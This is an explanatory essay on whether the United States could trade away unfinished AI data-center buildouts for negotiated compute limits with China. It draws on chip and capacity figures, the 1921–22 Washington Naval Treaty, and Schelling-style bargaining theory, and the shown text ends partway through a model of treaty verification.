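# AI compute buildouts as leverage for negotiated compute limits

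## What is a compute buildout, who has one, and what would a limit on it be?

A compute buildout is the data centers, computer chips and power supply that a country has under construction or planned, whoever owns them. "Compute" is short for computing power, and in this field it nearly always means the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The United States has by far the most compute. China, its main rival in AI, has a small fraction as much, and both countries are building more. If the two negotiated a limit on compute, they would have to decide what happens to half-built sites. One side might also offer concessions on those sites in exchange for the limit. In a partial precedent, the United States offered in 1921–22 to scrap warships it was still building, and Britain and Japan agreed to limit their own fleets.

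### Why compute matters

An AI model gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers until the model handles its example data well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs to training: data, algorithms and compute. With large language models, more compute has brought predictably better performance. Companies also need chips to deploy a model, because they run many copies of it at once to serve customers. Research needs chips too, because labs run many experiments to learn how to train their next model, and AI systems now do a growing part of that work.

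Compute is also the AI input that governments can most easily control. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model. Sastry and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect the large, power-hungry sites that AI needs, that owners can deny users access to chips, and that computing power is easy to measure. A handful of firms also control the key steps of chip production.

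More compute does not translate directly into better models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), an analysis for the research organization Forethought, puts the American lead over China at a few months in AI research but several years in compute. Methods leak between labs, and they also improve. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the usual estimate that the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability halves about every eight months. So any limit on compute restricts an input that keeps getting more productive.

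### Chips, buildings and electricity

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialized for the many simultaneous calculations that AI requires. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

Accelerators differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. The H100 is a chip Nvidia released in 2022, and AI companies used it more than any other in 2023 and 2024. Its peak speed is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic that leading labs now use. To convert a quantity of another chip, analysts divide that chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI,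 which tracks AI hardware, gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on specification sheets, and chips can run slower in practice, which would matter if a treaty adopted the unit.

Data centers house thousands of accelerators, which need power and cooling. A single chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a countertop microwave oven. By late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, and the world's AI data centers had a power capacity comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The largest site Epoch AI knows of is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It holds the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, and its computing equipment alone draws 1,246 megawatts.

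A data center needs both chips and power, so a shortage of either can stall a buildout. Chips may be the tighter bottleneck this year, since CNAS (2026) calls their production a binding constraint on the pace of construction. Chips and the equipment that houses and connects them also account for most of the cost. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-center estimates assumes $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. On that assumption, Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion, and a finished building with no servers or networks in it accounts for less than a third of its eventual cost.

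The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If talks lasted two years, the sites under discussion could be built from start to finish in that time.

### Who has how much

Estimates of the national shares agree only on the order of magnitude. In October 2026, Parrack put the American advantage over China at about 9 to 1. The same month, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, which is a ratio of about 7 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave shares of 77% and 12%.

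Part of the spread probably comes from what each analyst counts. American companies own chips in other countries, so a count by owner favors the United States more than a count by location. Whether a count includes smuggled chips also matters. American export controls, the rules that forbid or license sales abroad, have covered advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. If a count left those chips out and found a ratio of 9 to 1, adding them would lower it to 6 to 1.

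The gap looks much smaller in gigawatts, partly because that measure includes data centers that do ordinary computing, such as storing files and running websites, and China has plenty of those. Axios (2026) reported a finding by the research firm Rystad Energy that the United States had 42% of the world's installed data-center capacity in 2025, twice China's share. S&P Global puts US capacity at 62.2 gigawatts and China's at 34.0 for March 2026. Chinese AI sites also get less computing out of their electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of computing equipment and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or about 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200 per megawatt.

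Figures on construction are decent for the United States but almost nonexistent for China. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that 72% of the capacity under construction worldwide is in the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026) left China out of their chart of planned AI clusters through 2030 because they lacked information, and they treat their figures for China's existing systems as lower bounds.

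| | AI compute acquired since 2022, by Epoch AI's count | All data-center capacity in 2025, Rystad's figures in Axios | Data-center capacity under construction, by BloombergNEF's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 42% | 72% |
| China | about 10% | 21% | no separate figure |
| Rest of the world | about 18% | 37% | 28%, including China |

Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported 25.3 gigawatts of capacity under construction in the Americas in June. BloombergNEF counted 17 gigawatts there in the third quarter of 2025, out of 23.1 worldwide. That leaves about 6 gigawatts for Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific combined, so China cannot have had much capacity under construction unless the count left out a lot of it, which is quite possible.

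Companies have announced far more data center capacity than they are building. According to BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), the announced American pipeline grew by 101 gigawatts between December 2025 and July 2026. The firm expects the United States to have 118 gigawatts in 2030. The new announcements and the capacity already in service add up to more than that, so BloombergNEF evidently expects some of the planned data centers to be finished late or never.

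### Who owns it and who pays

Private companies own the American buildout. Five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The best-known AI developers mostly rent their compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists OpenAI's main suppliers as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's as Amazon and Google. Outside investors own parts of some sites through joint ventures, and some owners have pledged their data centers as collateral for loans. Outside money is likely to matter more, because Epoch AI projected in June that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Customers have already committed to 88.9% of the capacity under construction in the Americas, according to Data Centre Magazine. A navy owned the warships being built for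 it, but an American president who offered to halt the data centers would be offering property that belongs to others and that customers are waiting to use.

Companies also hold most of China's AI chips, as far as outsiders can tell. Epoch AI's "China" category covers firms headquartered there and does not imply state ownership. Huawei, for instance, owns the chips at Horinger. The state invests further up the supply chain, and Egan cites close to $100 billion for domestic chip production through a state-owned investment fund. Commercial AI revenue is lower than in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

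In the rest of the world, chips are often in one country and owned or used by companies from another. American cloud companies build abroad, and Chinese companies can rent computing offshore. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and a deal letting the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A limit on the chips inside a country's borders would count every chip on that campus toward the Emirates' total, while a limit on the chips a country's companies own would count each chip toward its owner's country.

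### Four kinds of limit

"Compute limit" can mean several things, which differ a lot in how much computing they would allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Some set a threshold, which can be an amount of computing (FLOP) or a speed (FLOP/s), and two would cap chip production. One way to sort the possible limits is by what the signatories would promise not to exceed.

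A **ceiling on a single training run** would bar developers from using more than a set number of FLOP to train one model. It would stop the largest new models, but most chips could still serve customers, run experiments and train smaller models, because RAND noted that American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models (the most capable of their day). Big sites would still be useful, and smaller ones could still exceed the ceiling given enough time. At theoretical peak speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, for example, would take about four days at Colossus 2 and about ten weeks at Horinger, though real runs reach only part of the peak and would take longer. A fixed ceiling also becomes less restrictive over time. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years a run just under the ceiling could produce a model that once took eight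 times as much compute.

**A ceiling on the stock of chips** would let each country hold only so many H100-equivalents. Of the four kinds of limit, this one is closest to the naval limit, which restricted fleets but not their voyages. It would hold back training, research and deployment together, so it would have the highest commercial cost. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a ceiling at twice the present stock would be reached in about eight months. Owners could use their chips as they pleased below the ceiling, so a company could still move chips from serving customers to training a very large model.

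**A halt to new construction** would require signatories to stop breaking ground, or to stop work on sites not yet in operation. Existing data centers would keep running at full power, and unless the agreement also covered refits, their owners could replace old chips with better ones. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020, so an operator who replaced A100s with B200s could roughly triple a data center's output on the same power. Because the halt would fix the number of buildings and the power supply, compute would grow more slowly, but it would not stop growing.

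A **ceiling on compute spent on AI research** would limit how much compute developers may use to make better AI, whether in one huge training run or in thousands of small experiments. Parrack calls this sort of policy "pacing", which means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping what labs spend on it, while deployment continues. Many people in the field worry about AI systems speeding up the building of their successors, and this limit addresses that danger most directly. It is also the hardest limit to observe, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Even for American sites, Epoch AI often cannot establish which company is using a data center, or how much of it.

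Only a stock ceiling or a construction halt would make a country give up part of its buildout. Under a training ceiling or a research ceiling, every planned site could still open, and its owner would sell the capacity for deployment. A government that offers a construction halt in a trade may want something other than a halt in return, such as a rival's promise to slow its research.

### Building in order to trade

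Suppose a government wants to limit compute and its rival does not. The rival is behind and hopes to catch up, so a freeze at present levels doesn't appeal to it. If the first government's companies keep building, the rival faces a gap that will widen unless somebody stops, and it may come to prefer a frozen gap to a growing one. The first government also gains something it can give up in a negotiation. In its strongest form, the argument is that building is the way to get a limit, and that a person who wants less compute in the world should for now want more data centers under construction. The United States seems the natural country to try this because it has most of the chips, most of the known construction, and sites that open within two years of breaking ground.

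Several groups raise this question or one close to it. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Researchers such as Parrack, and Koopmanschap and Barten, study what pacing would cost and how anyone could enforce a treaty. Others start from national security and care first about having the lead. Egan argues that the nation that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have critical leverage over the rules for its use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case from a company's perspective, arguing that democracies need a lead over China to get favorable terms from authoritarian states, and that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects while the American advantage is large.

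Egan and Anthropic, however, want the United States to keep its lead. The argument for building in order to trade also assumes that Washington would stop building if offered good enough terms, and that Beijing would believe that it would.

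## What made the naval bargain of 1921–22 possible?

In the naval bargain of 1921–22, the United States stopped a large building program in exchange for limits on its rivals, who believed the offer. Several circumstances favored the bargain, and historians still disagree about which mattered most.

### The offer and the treaty

The unfinished American warships belonged to a program that Congress had approved in 1916. It covered 156 vessels, including sixteen capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the most powerful warships of the time). During the First World War the navy gave priority to destroyers, because German submarines were the more urgent danger, and the capital ships fell behind. By the autumn of 1921 only one of the sixteen was finished. The others were between 4 and 86 percent complete, according to the historian Thomas Buckley in Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington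 Conference, 1921-22*. With all sixteen, the United States would have had the most modern and powerful battle fleet in the world.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, opened the naval talks at a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921. The delegates expected a speech of welcome, but Hughes proposed an immediate end to capital-ship building and gave figures for what each country should scrap (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). The United States had already spent more than $330 million on its fifteen unfinished ships. Hughes offered to scrap all of them, along with fifteen older battleships, if Britain gave up four planned battlecruisers, Japan gave up seven new ships, and both scrapped older ships.

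The table compares his proposal with the outcome. The figures for what each power finally gave up come from *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon.

| | New ships to scrap, as proposed | Older ships to scrap, as proposed | Total proposed | Total finally given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (228,000 tons) | 846,000 tons | 771,000 tons |
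| Britain | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,000 tons) | 583,000 tons | 591,000 tons |
| Japan | 7 (289,000 tons) | 10 (160,000 tons) | 449,000 tons | 415,000 tons |

American ships made up 57 percent of the new tonnage on these lists, so the United States, which had the most unfinished tonnage, was also offering to give up the most.

The five main naval powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set ceilings on capital ships of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, no signatory could start a new capital ship for ten years, and no later ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Aircraft carriers had separate ceilings in the same 5:5:3 ratio. The United States, Britain and Japan promised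 not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, though the United States could still build them in Hawaii. The treaty would run at least until the end of 1936, and any signatory could end it for everyone with two years' notice.

The ceilings applied to the fleets that the powers would have after replacing their old ships. Until then, each power could keep the ships that the treaty listed by name, which totaled 500,650 tons for the United States, 580,450 for Britain and 301,320 for Japan. Buckley notes that Britain and the United States were not due to reach parity until 1942. In *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, Maurer and Maurer (2023) count 66 capital ships that the three largest navies agreed to scrap or cancel.

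### Who could afford to keep building

Britain had won the war but could hardly pay for it. Its economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921, a fall it did not match until 2020, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, by John H. Maurer of the US Naval War College. Newspapers that usually supported the navy called for cuts. Prime Minister David Lloyd George did not want to give up Britain's naval lead, but he feared that an arms race with the United States would hold back the recovery and might end in war, as the race with Germany had. Britain also owed the United States a large war debt, and Lloyd George worried that Washington might respond to a naval challenge by demanding harsh repayment terms.

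Japan was struggling to pay for its ships. It planned an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers to counter the American program. According to The National Interest, the naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, when it took almost a third of all government spending. The economy shrank by more than 8 percent that year, and the government was seeking loans from Wall Street. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had designed the eight-eight plan, complained that the national wealth had not grown in proportion to naval spending.

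The United States had a recession too, which made cuts in military spending popular with voters, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton 2022). But it had come out of the war as a creditor with the world's largest economy, and its government could have paid for the ships if it had wanted to badly enough. It was less certain that either of its rivals could have.

### What to count, and how to check it

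To agree on a ratio, the three governments needed something to measure. Hughes proposed capital-ship tonnage, which American naval experts had advised him was a fair measure of a navy's relative strength. Navies weighed their ships in different ways, so the treaty introduced a common measure called standard displacement, the weight of a finished ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Leaving out fuel presumably suited navies that had to cross oceans, since a long-range ship could carry more of it without using up its country's allowance. The new measure applied only to future ships. Ships already in service kept their old national ratings, so the negotiators did not have to reweigh three fleets.

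Unfinished ships were harder to deal with. Hughes said the comparison should include "the extent of construction already effected", so that a partly built ship would add something to its owner's strength. In *The Naval Ratio*, a report from Washington that November, the Australian Press Association said it understood that the 5:5:3 ratio was based on existing strength, including partly built ships. This rule favored the United States, which had by far the most tonnage under construction. Ships that were only planned counted for almost nothing. Hughes asked Japan to abandon eight more ships it had not yet started, but he did not include them in the tonnage Japan would sacrifice.

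The rule nearly broke down over the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes had put it on the scrap list as a ship that Japan had launched but not completed. Japanese newspapers replied that it was already in commission and so part of the existing fleet. Japan had hurried to finish it so that the conference would have to accept it. The ship was faster than any American battleship and had 16-inch guns. Japan kept it and gave up an older ship, the *Settsu*. To balance the *Mutsu*, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, and both scrapped older ships in exchange. As a result, the three navies ended up with five modern battleships that Hughes had wanted to prevent.

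The treaty provided for no inspectors. The signatories only had to tell one another when they authorized, started and finished a replacement ship, and what its main dimensions were. That was probably enough for counting ships, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. Hughes could name his rivals' unfinished ships in his opening proposal, including two Japanese battlecruisers for which builders had only collected material.

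Tonnage was easier to falsify. Hoffman, a Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, wrote in 1991 that Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, converted from two of the unfinished battlecruisers, were also about 3,000 tons over their limit. Hoffman does not count Japan's later concealment of the armor and firepower of its *Yamato*-class battleships as cheating on the treaty, though some writers do, because Japan started the first of them in 1937, when the treaty was no longer in force.

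### Would the United States have finished the ships?

President Warren Harding had campaigned for a big navy, and in private he talked as if he meant to have one. About a month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that he would speak to the other powers "sweetly and patiently" at first. If they refused, he would tell them that "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that Harding said much the same to Hughes. Because the remark was private, it is evidence of what Harding intended, not of what persuaded Britain or Japan.

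Congress was much less keen. According to Hoffman, it had rejected a second large program in 1919, slowed work on the 1916 ships and cut personnel funds below what the existing fleet needed. Senator William Borah then pushed through a resolution calling for naval talks with Britain and Japan, which forced Harding to act. Buckley reports serious doubts within the administration that Congress would pay to finish the ships, let alone maintain them or build the smaller vessels that had to accompany them.

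Yet foreign governments could not count on Congress to stop the building. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, thought even a well-meaning administration was unlikely to abandon ships it had already started. The US Navy's General Board insisted on completing them. A refusal from Britain or Japan might well have changed the mood in Congress. Harding told Hughes and the navy secretary that the offer had to prove American good faith, so that Congress would back the administration's plans if another power turned it down. Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and helped prepare the proposal, did not believe either rival would accept, and he wanted them to take the blame for refusing.

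So the threat to finish the ships was stronger than the votes in Congress suggested, because a rejection of such a generous public offer could have persuaded Congress to fund them. We can't know whether it would have, since both rivals accepted. Congress's reluctance to pay for the ships also made it easier to believe that the United States would stop building. Hughes had also committed himself in front of the world's press, and The Spectator (1921) was printing his tonnage figures for British readers a week later. Once the treaty took effect, the powers had six months to make most of the condemned ships unfit for war and eighteen months to finish disposing of them, usually by sinking them or breaking them up. A government that changed its mind after that would have had to build new ships from scratch.

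Harding could have finished the program first and negotiated afterward. Buckley allows that this might have given him a stronger hand by around 1926, but he doubts that many Americans would have supported building an expensive fleet in order to scrap it. Delay would also have made the ships harder to give up, since the argument over the *Mutsu* had shown how attached a navy could become to a nearly finished ship. Maurer, in the same volume, estimates that three of the American battleships might have been ready within another eighteen months, and that seven more capital ships would probably have passed the halfway point. Two Japanese battleships were due in 1922.

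### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

The Japanese navy wanted 70 percent of American strength, partly to keep the American advantage below what an attack would require. Sadao Asada, in Goldstein and Maurer, explains that Japanese planners had obtained an American war plan and concluded that the US Navy needed at least a 1.5-to-1 advantage to cross the Pacific and win. With Japan at 70 percent of American tonnage, the American advantage would be about 1.4 to 1, just under that threshold. At 60 percent it would be about 1.7 to 1. In July 1921 a navy committee resolved that Japan "absolutely" required 70 percent or more.

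Katō Tomosaburō, who led the delegation, ignored the resolution, though he did bargain over the ratio. When he said publicly that Japan deserved slightly more than 60 percent, Hughes cabled the American ambassador in Tokyo to do his utmost to talk the Japanese government out of it (U.S. State Department, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan*). But Katō thought that avoiding war with the United States through diplomacy was the essence of national defense, and that American bases in Guam and the Philippines mattered more than a few points in the ratio.

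He asked the navy's leaders in Tokyo for their opinion. Their reply, which appears in Costlow (2022), *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, was that 70 percent was still mandatory but that it was also imperative for the conference to succeed. They expected a fiercer building race if it broke up over the ratio, and said "it is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically". They therefore accepted a lower figure as unavoidable. Katō had reached a similar conclusion about his own eight-eight fleet. When he heard about the American invitation, he said there was no chance of building the fleet and that he wanted to scrap it when he got the opportunity. He even saw an advantage in the inferior ratio, because a treaty would restrain two countries that could otherwise pull much further ahead.

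Katō accepted 60 percent in return for the freeze on Pacific fortifications. Without well-equipped bases in Guam or the Philippines, an American fleet would have had great difficulty fighting near Japan in the first months of a war. The freeze was a small concession for Hughes, who believed that Congress would never pay for such bases in peacetime. The Americans had another advantage in the bargaining because their codebreakers were reading Japanese cables. Dingman says the decoded messages confirmed press reports from Tokyo about Japan's conditions for accepting the ratio.

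The naval treaty was also part of a wider settlement. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, and the United States wanted that alliance ended. The Four-Power Treaty, which France also signed, replaced it with a promise to consult over disputes in the Pacific. Lodge explicitly linked this treaty to the naval one by having the Senate vote on it first. Nine countries signed another agreement on equal access to trade with China. Japan also agreed to withdraw its troops from Siberia and to return political control of Shantung to China, though it kept some economic privileges there. These arrangements gave Washington political gains to set against the ships it lost, and they made the weaker American position in the western Pacific seem less dangerous.

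Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō could deliver all this because he was an admiral. In Asada's account, Prime Minister Hara chose him as the only man who could restrain the navy. His chief naval expert, Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, sent dissenting telegrams to Tokyo behind his back, but the minister had already won over the government and the navy's most revered admiral through a private channel. On the day Japan accepted the 60 percent ratio, Katō Kanji wept and shouted that war with America had begun.

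### Did American building force the deal?

Maurer and Maurer are among the historians who argue that Britain and Japan came to terms because they expected the United States to outbuild them. Austen Chamberlain, who ran the British treasury, had little doubt that the United States would win a building race because of its resources. Katō had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan was not up to one. If this account is right, the fifteen hulls mattered because they showed what American shipyards could do.

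Others think the treaty mostly formalized what was happening anyway. Hoffman points out that the British cabinet decided to halt all warship construction in August 1919, and that Congress was severely underfunding the American program well before Hughes spoke. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz suggested that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics already ruled out heavy spending on battleships.

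The first of Costlow's five lessons is that arms control usually ratifies decisions that governments have already made, and he cites Katō's wish to scrap the eight-eight fleet. His second is that the capacity to build weapons is fundamental, citing the Tokyo admirals who knew they could not compete. The two lessons are in tension, because if Japan had already decided to stop building, it did not need pressure from American shipbuilding.

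Forecasts of what would have happened without a treaty vary just as much. Buckley gives an estimated 1928 ratio of 10 for the United States, 11 for Britain and 9 for Japan if all three had completed their programs. Hoffman says Japan would have had 55 percent of American strength without an agreement, which is less than the treaty gave it. He must be assuming much less Japanese building. The United States gained enormously from the treaty if Buckley's figures are right, but Hoffman's imply that the treaty slightly favored Japan.

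The case that everyone was already stopping is weakest for Britain. Maurer argues in Goldstein and Maurer that British leaders halted their program hoping the Americans would follow, but the Americans did not. Britain sought a naval agreement at the Paris peace conference and again through a special ambassador later in 1919, and failed both times. By the winter of 1920–21 the government had reluctantly decided to build again if another attempt failed, and had at least eight new capital ships in mind. The naval staffs did not expect anything as drastic as Hughes's plan and were preparing for a treaty that would let a good deal of construction continue.

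The two explanations are hard to separate in Japan's case. Katō thought Japan could not afford the fleet he had wanted in order to keep up with the United States. A smaller American program would have called for a smaller Japanese one, which Japan might have been able to pay for. Both sides of the dispute can therefore quote him. The evidence seems to favor a mixed account, in which American capacity made the race look hopeless and money troubles made the British and Japanese governments willing to admit it.

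The dispute matters to anyone who hopes to use the method again. If American capacity forced the deal, a government that wants a limit should be able to outbuild its rival and let the rival see that it can. Maurer and Maurer draw roughly this lesson for nuclear weapons, recommending that the United States modernize its arsenal as the best preparation for future arms control. If the treaty only recorded decisions already made, extra building would be wasted and could even revive a competition the other side was about to leave. The government would instead need to notice when a rival wants to stop and offer it terms it can defend at home. On either account, the method would do little against a rival that wanted to race and could pay for it.

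### What happened next

The competition moved to smaller ships. Hughes had also proposed ceilings for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France refused them and Britain wanted more cruisers. Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programs. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them, but one at London in 1930 succeeded for a few years. Katō Tomosaburō had died in 1923, and Katō Kanji's faction gradually took over the Japanese navy. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the limits ended at the close of 1936.

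The bargain had lasted about as long as its signatories had promised. Five conditions had made it possible:

1. **Financial strain on the rivals.** Britain and Japan doubted that they could pay for a race, and both had governments that wanted to spend less.
2. **A shared counting rule that each side could check.** Tonnage gave them a common unit, partly built ships had a place in the comparison, and a battleship was too large to build unnoticed.
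3. **A believable threat to finish.** The United States had the money and the shipyards, and a rejected offer might have brought Congress around.
4. **A believable promise to stop.** Congress did not want to pay for the ships, Hughes had offered them up in public, and scrapping was very hard to reverse.
5. **Terms the weaker side could accept.** Japan got a freeze on Pacific bases in return for its smaller fleet, and it had a negotiator with the authority to make the trade.

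## How can an unfinished program buy an agreement?

A state can trade away an unfinished program if both it and its rival would rather have limits than see the program finished. Arms-control writers call such a program a bargaining chip. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, applies the term to any weapon, old or new, that a government keeps in order to have something to trade. The reasoning behind the practice owes most to the American economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1960s on how threats persuade.

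### Threats and assurances

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from starting something, from what he calls compellence, which aims to make an adversary do something. A government that wants to deter prepares its response and waits, hoping never to use it. Compellence usually requires the threatening side to move first, because often the only way to become committed to an action is to begin it. A naval blockade works like this, and so does a building program that a government hopes to exchange for a limit, since few rivals would give up ships to stop a fleet that has only been announced.

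A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because nobody has to carry it out if it works. But a government that uses compellent pressure has to act first, and it must be able to keep up the pressure until its rival gives way. If it can barely afford its own program, the rival can wait instead of agreeing to limits.

Compellence also needs a deadline. Schelling points out that an adversary given too little time cannot comply, while one given too much does not need to. Construction provides a rough deadline, because a finished ship or data center is usually harder for the builder to give up than a half-finished one. But the adversary cannot tell from construction alone what would make the builder stop. "Stop where you are" is a clear demand, but "go back" is unclear unless it specifies how far. Hughes specified this in 1921 by listing the ships to scrap.

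Every threat also depends on a promise. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. A rival that expects the builder to finish regardless gains nothing by conceding and may as well race harder. When a threat is meant to deter, the assurance becomes more credible each day that nobody shoots, but when it is meant to compel action, the assurance is harder to demonstrate in advance because the adversary may suspect that a second demand will follow, as often happens with blackmail. Schelling mainly suggests building a long record of keeping one's word. Harvard's Belfer Center describes work by Pauly, who studies such assurances in the nuclear histories of Iran, Libya, North Korea and South Africa because he expects them to be least believable there. It is also unclear who could give such an assurance for privately owned data centers.

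A government that builds compute to trade for limits can get a deal only if its rival would do worse by racing than by accepting. The builder must prefer finishing the program to stopping without a deal, or the rival can refuse and wait for it to give up. The builder must also prefer the deal to finishing, or it will not stop when the rival agrees. But whatever makes the finished program more attractive to the builder makes its threat to finish more believable and its promise to stop less believable.

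### A worked example

Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth 100, which stands for influence, security and income together. If they race, the leader gets 70 and the rival 30, but the leader loses 20 by racing and the rival loses 15. Racing is therefore worth 50 to the leader and 15 to the rival. If they make a deal, they divide the 100 and avoid those losses. The rival will accept any share of 15 or more, and the leader will concede up to 50, because racing would leave it with the other 50. The splits that give the rival between 15 and 50 are the bargaining range, the set of deals that neither side would reject in favor of racing. The range is 35 wide, which equals the two countries' combined losses from racing.

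Coe and Vaynman (2019) start from the same observation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that arming is a puzzle because states could negotiate the outcome it would produce and save the expense.

If building earns the leader 30 instead of costing it 20, perhaps because customers pay to use what it builds, racing is worth 70 + 30 = 100 to the leader. That is the whole prize, so the leader concedes nothing, and the range closes because the rival still wants at least 15. The range closes as soon as building earns the leader more than 15, since the leader's profit then exceeds the rival's cost and the two countries together gain by racing. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI building pays for itself.

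A shared danger can reopen the range of shares that both countries would accept. Suppose racing also carries a risk of disaster that each country counts as a loss of 40. Racing is now worth 60 to the leader, which would concede up to 40, and −25 to the rival, which would accept any share. If only the leader believed in the danger, the rival would still demand at least 15, and the range would run from 15 to 40. If only the rival believed in it, the leader would still value the race at 100, and the rival would have to offer something from outside the prize.

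| | Value of racing to the leader | Value of racing to the rival | Shares for the rival that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing costs both sides | 50 | 15 | 15 to 50 |
| Building earns the leader 30 | 100 | 15 | none |
| The same, with a shared danger of 40 | 60 | −25 | 0 to 40 |

A numerical example also shows the conflict between threat and promise. Let F be what finishing is worth to the leader, and S what it would have left if it stopped alone while the rival carried on. The leader's threat to finish is credible only if F is greater than S. The leader will concede at most 100 − F, so if the rival insists on 15, a deal requires F to be no more than 85. Each extra point of F makes the threat one point stronger and cuts the largest possible concession by one. If S is 40, the leader can use its program as a bargaining chip only when F is above 40 and no more than 85. If F is 100, the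 threat is credible but the leader has no reason to trade.

F also rises as the work goes on, because money already spent is gone whether or not anyone signs. In the version where racing costs both sides, if the leader has already paid 15 of its 20 and the rival 10 of its 15, each needs only 5 more to finish. Finishing is now worth 65 to the leader and 25 to the rival, and the range has shrunk from 15–50 to 25–35. The builder has to get far enough to be believed, but every further month of construction leaves less to save by stopping. Japan's refusal to give up the nearly complete *Mutsu* fits this pattern, though national pride also played a large part.

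The example makes several simplifications. Both countries know all the numbers, whereas real governments guess at each other's costs and have reasons to mislead. This uncertainty can help the builder, because the strength of its threat depends on what the rival thinks F is, while the size of its concession depends on what F really is. A builder that privately cares little about its program might therefore get good terms for it. The example also fixes the size of the prize, though a technology with civilian uses could enlarge it. It treats each country as a single actor, though a country's navy, legislature and companies can want different things. Finally, it assumes that the rival cannot start a program just to have something to trade, and that neither country cheats.

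### Why checking a deal can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman think the fear of cheating cannot fully explain why states so rarely limit their arms, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. The difficulty, in their account, is that inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side learns how to win a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

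In their model, one state might arm in secret and another watches it. A deal holds only if the first state would lose more by cheating than it could expect to gain. If we ignore the discount for delay, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

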